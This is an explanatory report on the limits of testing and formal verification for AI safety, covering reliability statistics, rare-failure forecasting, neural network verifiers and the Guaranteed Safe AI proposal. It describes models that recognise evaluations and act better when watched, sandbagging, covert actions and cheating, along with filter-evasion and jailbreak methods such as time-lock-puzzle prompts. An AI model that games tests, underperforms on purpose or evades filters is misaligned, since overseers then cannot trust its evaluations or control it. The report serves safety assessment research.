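The file assistant's 3,000 clean sessions ruled out, at 95% confidence, any violation rate above about one in 1,000. If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. One failure raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

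Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below a limit means only that a system that failed more often would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the tests. The probability that the true rate is below the limit is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how plausible a low rate was before testing.

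Showing that a system meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take about 340,000 years of failure-free testing on a single unit, or 340 years on 1,000 units running day and night. For a chatbot, a million test conversations without a failure would put the upper limit on its failure rate at three per million. At a billion conversations a day, that still allows up to 3,000 failures daily.

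Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* applies the same formula to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, measuring their death rate to within 20%, rather than just putting a limit on it, would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

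Reported crashes are about 170 times as common as deaths, so about 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show that a self-driving car matches the human crash rate. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015, but had been in 11 crashes. Road tests can therefore measure the crash rate of such cars long before their fatality rate.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

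*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in 1993 by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, describes the limits of testing for flight software. Its example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce a single failure. Testing ten thousand copies at once would reduce that average to 114 years.

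They also examined two possible shortcuts. The first was to correct each fault as it appeared and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The common faults appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves the program less.

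The other shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version failed once in a million executions and the program ran once a second, independent failures would make the chance of system failure about one in 100 million per hour. Without the assumption of independence, the chance could be anything up to about one in 100 per hour. Testing can't establish independence either, because simultaneous failures are themselves rare. If they happened once in ten million hours, a team could test for 100 years and probably never see one.

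Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean run implies about the future. For an observer who starts with no other information, they derived

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the number of failure-free hours so far. After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance that the system will run for another 1,000 without failing. For a 95% chance, the test must last 19 times as long as the period of use.

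An observer with good reasons to trust the system before testing can claim more. But after 1,000 hours of testing, the observer can believe that the system would typically run for a million hours without failing only if they essentially believed it already. Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that could justify such a belief and found that each kind had limits. For example, if a development method has produced ten successful systems in ten attempts, an observer with no other information should still give the eleventh a one-in-twelve chance of failing to meet its target. Combining different kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, but they judged that it did not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

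Industry practice has not resolved this. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level, but another part acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Later writers often cited the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had never proposed one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing people can afford. Cheap computers had already made very long simulated tests feasible, so the greater doubt was whether the test equipment was sound and could recognise a failure.

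Butler and Finelli had identified a related exception for systems that receive inputs rarely. A system that receives one input a day and needs a tenth of a second to process it could meet their target after about 1.3 years of testing, because a test can supply the inputs without the wait between them. Flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so it can't run much faster in a test than in the air.

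A chatbot can be tested faster because many copies can hold test conversations at once. To bring the limit down to one failure a day in a service with a billion daily conversations, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure. The computers that run the service could do that in three days if they did nothing else. This would be expensive, but far more practical than testing for 340,000 years. The result would be only as good as the test conversations and the method of judging them.

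### Adding evidence from before the tests

Assessors usually have some evidence before testing, such as design reviews, simulations or experience with similar products, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine it with test results. The usual method requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing. Few assessors can justify one, and when failures are rare, the conclusion may depend heavily on the parts they made up.

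Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by asking for less. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states a target failure rate ε, a probability θ that the system already meets it, and the lowest rate that current technology could achieve. Many prior distributions fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion and uses that. After n failure-free miles, the probability that the rate is at or below an acceptable level p, which is higher than ε, is at least

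θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose p is the death rate for human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the developer aims for a car 100 times safer. The formula gives the number of miles the car must drive without a death for a 95% probability that it is at least as safe as a human driver.

| Confidence before road tests that the car meets the developer's target | Failure-free miles needed |
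|---|---|
| 10% | 480 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

Strong earlier evidence can cut the required driving by three-quarters, but a single death during testing can greatly increase it. Suppose the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car meets its target and considers one death in 10¹⁵ miles the lowest achievable rate. One death then raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. This is because, in the least favourable case, a death would be almost impossible in a car that met its target, so the death is strong evidence that the car does not meet it.

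It is hard to say what would justify 90% confidence in a frontier model. For simple protection software, an assessor may have grounds to think that it contains no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules this out for self-driving software because such software relies on imperfect machine learning to do a complex task. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to a general-purpose model. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence on simpler safety subsystems that surround the machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

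### What the bound assumes about a frontier model

The rule of three assumes that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability always depends on its environment, and noted that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another. A chatbot's developer can sample past conversations or run a small public trial to approximate real use, but people use a more capable model for new purposes. Suppose a model fails only when it discusses drug interactions. If the share of users who ask about them rises tenfold after release, so does the overall failure rate, even though the model has not changed.

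The tests must also be independent. A tester can produce a million prompts by writing 50 and having a program make 20,000 variations of each. If all the variations of a prompt succeed or fail together, the tester has really run 50 tests, and the limit on the failure rate is 3/50, or 6%, instead of three in a million. Real test sets fall somewhere between these extremes, and a tester can't tell the effective number of tests from the size of the set.

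The system also has to stay the same during testing, because the calculation is valid only if the failure rate is fixed. If a developer fine-tunes the model halfway through, the earlier results no longer count in full. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to changed systems, but the assessor must then state how likely the change is to have made the system worse. For a neural network, that is hard to judge from the size of the change.

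Testing also requires a judge to recognise each failure. If the judge misses half of all failures at random, the limit only doubles to 6/n. But if it never notices a particular kind of failure, such as a subtle security flaw in code that otherwise works, the tests establish nothing about that kind. Large tests need an automated judge, which will also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 conversations, people would have 300,000 false alarms to review in a test of three billion. Even careful reviewers may disagree about what counts as a failure, and this can greatly change the result. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon changed more than twentyfold depending on how it treated cheating.

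Failure counts can also mislead if they don't record what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can allow or override a car's planned movement. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. The paper shows that if the log doesn't distinguish between these failures, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the data cautiously. Similarly, "four failures in 50,000 conversations" might mean four refusals of harmless questions or four sets of instructions for a weapon.

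They also describe how the monitor's actions can hide whether it needed to act. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. An assessor has to work out what would have happened without the braking, usually by simulation. The same difficulty arises when a filter stops an AI agent before it completes an action.

Finally, the calculation doesn't account for attackers. It puts an upper bound on the average failure rate over randomly chosen uses, but an attacker looks for the worst case. Suppose one prompt in a billion makes a model explain how to build a weapon. The average failure rate is then very low, and a million random tests will almost certainly miss the prompt. Once someone finds it and posts it online, anyone can use it, and the old average no longer applies because the prompt is no longer rare.

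### Models that recognise a test

A language model can detect clues in its input that distinguish a test from real use, such as an implausible company name or an opportunity to misbehave that looks too convenient.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models can tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats, which is concerning because agents can do more damage.

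A model's recognition that it is being tested undermines the test only if it changes what the model does. A 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, provides evidence that it can. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in their tests, but the models often wrote in their chain of thought that they might be in an evaluation. When the researchers raised or lowered this awareness, the rate of covert actions moved in the opposite direction. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

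Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. Apollo Research ran into this problem when it tested Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for the model. Apollo saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but found that the model often remarked that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and it gave no formal assessment.

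In the worst case, a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. Suppose the file assistant does this, and recognises 80% of the 3,000 test sessions it passes. Only the other 600 sessions are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, so the limit given by the rule of three rises from one violation in 1,000 sessions to one in 200. If the assistant recognises every test, the rule gives no limit, however many sessions it passes.

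Testers do not know how often a model recognises that it is being tested. They can count how often it mentions a test in its written reasoning, but it may recognise other tests without mentioning them. Developers can make tests harder to recognise by replaying conversations from real use. This works for everyday requests, but few real records exist of a model with an opportunity to copy its own weights or sabotage a power station, so testers have to invent those situations.

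### Why failing to find a capability does not rule it out

The rule of three puts an upper bound on how often a system does something in a particular kind of use, so it concerns disposition rather than capability. One success shows that the system has a capability, but a thousand failed attempts may only show that the tester used the wrong method.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. In their clearest example, GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws called buffer overflows. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several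 times. The 5% result was accurate for the original setup but a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve with the model.

A model may also lack one part of a dangerous skill during the test and later pick it up from instructions in its prompt. Or it may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning on correct answers can expose sandbagging, but no one can supply correct answers for a kind of attack that no human has discovered.

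Failed attempts to misuse a model are still some evidence that others will fail. If a skilled team with months to work and permission to fine-tune a model can't get it to help with a weapon, an amateur using the public version will probably fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for misuse by people, provided that the testers are better than the attackers at bringing out the model's capabilities. They doubt that current testers are good enough, especially compared with a state's specialists. The testers' advantage also disappears if attackers obtain the weights. This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI system that acts against its developers' intentions, since the system might use abilities that no human tester has managed to elicit.

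Under the rule of three, running ten times as many tests without a failure makes the upper limit on the failure rate ten times lower. Testers have no similar rule for calculating how much another month of elicitation reduces the chance that a capability remains hidden. This matters because AI companies had implicitly treated low scores on dangerous-capability tests as grounds for release, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*.

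### Estimating failures that are too rare to see

Testers can learn more from each prompt if they measure how close the model came to failing. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in 10,000 attempts, a single attempt will almost certainly show a refusal. By measuring the probability of compliance, testers can detect this weakness, which matters when the model receives many such requests.

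Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict the worst failures in a much larger set of queries. For each query, they estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record floods and other maxima, suggests that the highest scores should increase roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

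Suppose, with invented figures, that the worst query in a typical 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The straight line then gives these forecasts:

| Number of queries | Highest chance of dangerous instructions from any one query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
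| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A tester who took one answer per query would probably have seen no failures in the first 1,000 queries and concluded that the model was safe.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. The predicted probability for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual probability in 72% of cases. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, this rose to 86%. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from average behaviour.

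The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these probabilities were tiny, so even a large relative error could make little practical difference. In a smaller trial that sampled complete answers, the method was used to predict whether any query would produce useful instructions more than half the time, and it was right in 75% of cases.

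The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt to the model. In these experiments it extrapolates by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would take six. Jones and colleagues expect the straight-line trend to continue. Butler and Finelli objected to this kind of extrapolation in 1993, arguing that a reliability model's accuracy at moderate reliability is little reason to trust it at extreme reliability. Nobody has yet tested the trend at that scale, so a forecast for a billion queries is more useful as a warning than as a guarantee.

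Forecasts of this kind need an estimate of p for each query, which takes many samples when p is small. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate p with fewer samples. The researchers steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers, then weight each answer it gives by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If steering raises the chance of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in 100, then 10,000 samples yield about 100 examples, where the original model would probably have yielded none. This makes a known kind of failure easier to measure, but a tester still has to know which behaviour to steer towards.

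### Claims that testing supports well

Testing is most conclusive when it finds a behaviour. A single genuine transcript of an agent breaking into a computer system proves that the agent can do so in those conditions, even if the tests were not independent or did not represent ordinary use.

Tests also work well for failures that are fairly common. For example, a hospital can learn a lot about whether a model makes errors in more than 1% of its discharge letters by having doctors choose 300 letters at random from real cases and check them carefully. It can repeat the test whenever the model changes.

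Developers can also use tests to compare two versions of a model. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version has halved a 1% failure rate, they need about 4,700 tests of each version. If the original rate is one in a million, they need about 47 million of each. A bias that affects both versions equally, such as an overly strict judge, often matters less for comparing the versions than for estimating their failure rates.

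Claims about the near future are also easier to support than claims about a system's lifetime. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 1,900 hours without a failure give a 95% chance of another 100 without one. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Bishop and colleagues that builds on the same idea for self-driving cars. An operator starts with a small deployment and uses its safe operation to justify a larger one, which limits the damage while the evidence is still weak. This approach suits accidents that do little harm when the fleet is small, but it protects much less against a failure that would be catastrophic the first time it happened.

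## Can the behaviour of an AI system be proved?

A mathematical proof covers every input in a stated set, including those an attacker would look for, while tests cover only the inputs somebody tried. Computer scientists have proved useful properties of small neural networks since 2017, but nobody has come close to proving that a frontier model will not help anyone build a weapon. The obstacles are the amount of computation required and the need to define "help build a weapon" mathematically.

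### Checking a whole region of inputs

A neural-network verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a property that the output should have, and tries either to prove that the property holds for every input in the region or to find a counterexample. For example, the region might be every image that differs only slightly from a photograph of a stop sign, and the property might be that the network still labels the image a stop sign. The region contains too many images to test individually, so the verifier has to analyse them all at once.

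Each unit of a network, called a neuron, adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A tiny example network has one input, x, between 0 and 1. Two neurons each compute ReLU(x), and the output y is the first minus the second, so y is always 0. The quickest way to verify this is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so the method puts y between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. This range is too wide because the method does not account for both neurons receiving the same x.

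This range is an over-approximation, meaning it contains every output the network can produce and some it can't. If the whole range has the desired property, the verifier has a proof. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive. Here, intervals cannot prove even that y stays below 0.9.

One remedy is to split the region. If the verifier treats x from 0 to 0.5 and x from 0.5 to 1 separately, it bounds y between −0.5 and 0.5 on each half. With 100 pieces, the range shrinks to ±0.01. But dividing every input this finely for a network with five inputs would take 100⁵ pieces, or ten billion.

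Another remedy is to record how quantities depend on one another. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) describes zonotopes, which express each quantity as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns. In the example, x = 0.5 + 0.5ε, where ε can be anything from −1 to 1. Since x is never negative, both neurons pass it on unchanged, and

y = (0.5 + 0.5ε) − (0.5 + 0.5ε) = 0

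which is exactly right.

Zonotopes lose this precision if x can range from −1 to 1, because ReLU then bends in the middle of the range. The verifier has to enclose the bent line between two straight ones, so it writes each neuron's value as 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25δ, with a separate unknown δ between −1 and 1 for each neuron. The x terms cancel in the subtraction but the two unknowns don't, so the range for y is −0.5 to 0.5. Each extra unknown also slows the calculation. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), practitioners therefore remove some from time to time.

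An exact search avoids approximation by considering each neuron's two states, off (output zero) and on (input unchanged). Once the verifier has fixed every neuron's state, the network becomes a set of linear equations that standard methods can solve. In the example, the only two cases are x below zero and x above zero, and both give y = 0. But 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. The best current tools combine the two approaches by calculating a quick over-approximation, then splitting only the cases where it is inconclusive.

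### From collision avoidance to the 2026 competition

The best-known early success was Reluplex, a verifier that Katz and colleagues published in 2017. They applied it to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose designers had replaced a very large table of advice with 45 small networks. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five measurements, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice. One property they checked was that the network must not report that the aircraft is clear of conflict when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved some properties and found violations of others. Queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

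Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far the field has come. The organisers now allow just under two minutes for each collision-avoidance query. Of the 3,373 queries in the main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The networks varied widely in size:

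| Network | Weights | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety conditions hold in every state the system can be in |
| Sentence classifiers for chatbots | 4,000 | The label is the same throughout a box around a sentence and its paraphrases |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is suitable over ranges of distance, direction and speed |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives changes of up to 1/255 in each pixel |
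| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives small changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 values |

Verifying VGGNet-16 is less of an achievement than the network's size suggests, since it accounts for only 18 queries and some of them change a single pixel. The vision transformer benchmark is more relevant because language models use the same basic architecture, which is harder to verify. Its two networks are deliberately shallow and narrow, and they label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. GPT-3, from 2020, has over two million times as many weights as the larger of the two.

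Most of the properties are also local. A proof that small changes to one photograph leave its label unchanged does not apply to any other photograph. The control-system certificates cover every state, but those networks have at most six inputs.

Researchers have also tried to verify the sentence classifiers, which are closer to a chatbot. One of them detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A much larger language model first turns the sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that takes this list as input. The researchers generated paraphrases of each sentence and drew a box around the resulting lists. The proof doesn't apply if a user's phrasing falls outside the box.

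Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ordinary networks label over 95% of a standard set of small images correctly. One network in the competition that was trained for verification labels 83.5% of them correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66.0% of the images keep their correct label when each pixel changes by up to 2/255. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 labels 57.2% correctly, and a verifier could prove that 35.5% keep their correct label under those changes.

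Verifiers can also contain bugs. In the main track, NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the computer that runs the network rounds numbers, so a proof can fail for the network in use if an output lies very close to the boundary. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that another program can check, so that users no longer have to trust the whole verifier.

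### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some people argue that proving an AI system safe is impossible in principle, often citing a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's input-output behaviour has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others don't.

No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever output a forbidden command. If one could, it could also determine whether any program P eventually finishes. We would hide P's output and add a line that outputs a forbidden command once P has finished, so the new program would break the rule exactly when P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine whether every program finishes.

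The theorem rules out a method that works for every program. It still allows proofs about particular programs, and checkers that sometimes return "don't know", as neural-network verifiers do. A cautious engineer can reject any program that gets this answer, but will then reject some safe programs too.

Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to a language model that answers prompts of limited length, because the model has finitely many possible inputs and always finishes. Someone could in principle calculate its output for every prompt, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹) possible prompts of 1,000 fragments, which is too many to check. An agent that runs its own programs and stores its own notes is closer to the programs the theorem covers, though its owner can limit its memory and running time.

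The practical barrier is therefore the amount of computation required. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. One set of networks in the competition, built to check verifiers for bugs, also illustrates the difficulty. Each network encodes a logic puzzle with up to 100 true-or-false variables, and a counterexample exists only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was always fast could therefore solve any such puzzle quickly. But both results concern the worst case, and the 94% success rate shows that many networks people want to verify are easier.

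Engineers can also design a system to make its behaviour easier to prove. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo and colleagues accept that no method can check an arbitrary AI model. They propose building models from operations already proved safe and guaranteeing that the model always stops. Conventional software offers a precedent. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, designed it with verification in mind and proved that its code meets its specification. The proof took around 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code. Nobody knows how to build a frontier model this way, because training sets its weights and engineers don't choose them for reasons a proof could use.

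### Hardness results for filters and alignment

More recent theorems concern language models directly, and their implications depend on their assumptions. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues studied filters that screen prompts. They assume the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are messages that nobody can open without a set amount of step-by-step computation. An attacker hides a harmful request inside such a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. The model has enough computing power to open it, but a filter with much less cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

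They prove that this can happen for some models, not that it happens for all. The result would not apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model, but such a filter might cost as much to run as the model does. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. The result is a serious problem for a filter that has to judge the meaning of a text. It matters less for the file assistant's checking program, because a command to delete a file has to reach the disk in a form the disk can carry out, and the program can check it there.

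*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), by Wolf and colleagues, proves that if training makes an unwanted behaviour rare without eliminating it, some prompt can bring it out, and that longer prompts can do so more reliably. The proof treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, with the prompt as evidence about which one is producing the text.

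Suppose a model is a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. The badly behaved part starts with odds of one in a million, and an attacker writes sentences that are each twice as likely to come from it as from the other part. Each sentence doubles the odds, so after 20 sentences they are about even, and after 30 they are about 1,000 to one in favour of bad behaviour. If better training reduced the initial odds to one in a trillion, the attacker would need about 40 sentences to make them even. The developer could limit the length of prompts, but this would make the model less useful. It is uncertain how closely real models resemble such a mixture.

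Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) treats alignment as a negotiation in which people and AI systems must reach approximate agreement on a list of objectives. The communication this takes grows with the number of participants and objectives, so Nayebi concludes that nobody can feasibly encode all human values. The paper also gives procedures for reaching agreement that are practical when the list is short, which supports aiming for guarantees about a few important objectives.

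### Shorter proofs from understanding the model

A proof can avoid checking every input if it uses knowledge of how the model works. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithm a trained network has learned, aims to supply that knowledge. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained very small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list, then proved lower limits on how often the models were right.

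If a model's task is to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, a computer can run it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists. That gives the exact accuracy, but each extra number in the list multiplies the work by 64. A shorter proof uses the model's mechanism. If the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, the proof only has to show that this attention is always strong enough to outweigh everything else, which takes far fewer calculations.

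Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the mechanism, and a more accurate understanding gave tighter limits. The main difficulty was the small irregularities left in the weights after the researchers had explained the mechanism. Because these follow no pattern, a short proof has to use the worst case for each one, and the resulting errors add up. A frontier model has far more weights and no short description of its task, so the errors would probably make the limits too loose to be useful unless interpretability improves a great deal.

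Researchers usually interpret larger models through a stand-in, a simpler network that imitates one part of the model and has features that people can label. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that this can be misleading. In one example, the features active for a sentence about culturing a pathogen would have alerted a safety auditor, but after a slight rewording, the main features were about workplace culture. Using one stand-in for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, they also compared the 20 most active features before and after replacing a single word with a synonym. In the worst layer, the overlap was 0.27, where 1 means no change.

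They then used verification to prove an upper limit on the difference between the stand-in and the model. Training the stand-in to lower this limit reduced it by about 90% in one layer. Even then, only two or three of the 20 main features could be proved to stay active. GPT-2 itself may be part of the cause, since it changed its next-word prediction in 21% of the mildest rewordings.

These proofs cover each layer separately, because current verifiers cannot follow a region of inputs through the whole of GPT-2. Ladner and Althoff instead constructed a new region at each layer from examples.

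### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose proving claims about an AI system's effects on the world. Their approach uses a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

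For an AI that balances an electricity grid, the world model would include the physics of the grid, how demand varies and how equipment fails. The specification might allow at most one major blackout in 1,000 years. The verifier would have to show that the AI's control decisions keep the risk below that level. The certificate could be a full proof or an upper limit on a probability. If neither is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues would also accept an estimate that approaches a reliable limit as the verifier uses more computing power.

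The guarantee covers the AI together with the hardware and software around it, so it may not require a proof about the model's weights. A developer could leave the model unverified and prove that a separate component blocks unsafe actions. This avoids much of the problem of scale but makes the world model and the specification even more important.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot provide the same confidence as proof. Someone could hide a trigger in a model so that detecting it is cryptographically hard, and users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. The researchers also compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a deeper theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This supports their case for theory, but bridge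 engineers can calculate loads far more easily than anyone can calculate the effects of a general-purpose AI on society.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that the world model may be wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that the threats people fear most, such as engineered diseases, involve biological and social processes too complex to model accurately, and that nobody could measure their starting conditions well enough. A simple inequality shows the consequence:

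P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the assumptions hold) + P(the assumptions fail)

If the verifier proves that the first term is below one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important, the guaranteed limit is about 1%, and a more rigorous proof would not lower that limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a verifier can use many world models at once, or a probability distribution over them, and that each model should deliberately exaggerate what might go wrong. If the wind could reach 100 kilometres an hour, for example, the model can allow for 150. In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, also wants monitors to compare the system's observations with the world model while the system operates and report any conflict. These measures help if a model gets the size of a danger wrong, or if an error becomes visible before it does harm, but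 they offer little protection against a possibility that none of the models contains.

The next objection is that harm is hard to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to define formally, though they point to theoretical definitions of both. They suggest defining harm separately for each context and using several specifications in case one is faulty. Ammann suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This works well for a blackout, which everyone can recognise. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that persuades a lonely user to leave a marriage, because people disagree about whether that is harm.

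Bloomfield and Rushby criticise this proposal for covering only three of the eight steps of safety engineering and leaving out hazard analysis and the validation of requirements. They credit it with going further than the company frameworks they had examined, and acknowledge that the missing steps may be implicit.

The definition of Guaranteed Safe AI partly answers the objection. It requires the world model to include every potential future effect relevant to the specification, and nobody could meet that requirement without analysing hazards. Ammann's 2026 plan goes further by funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases in a specification, which is a form of requirements validation. However, the original definition gives no procedure for discovering an effect that nobody has thought of, so the objection still applies.

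### What became of ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put these ideas into practice through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which David Dalrymple initially directed. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper" that checks the AI's proposals before they take effect.

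The plan depended on a forecast of AI capability that turned out to be too low. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. ARIA had been about to give a team £18 million to develop specialised AI for writing the necessary models and proofs. It cancelled the funding competition because general-purpose models seemed likely to acquire those skills anyway, and moved the money to software tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

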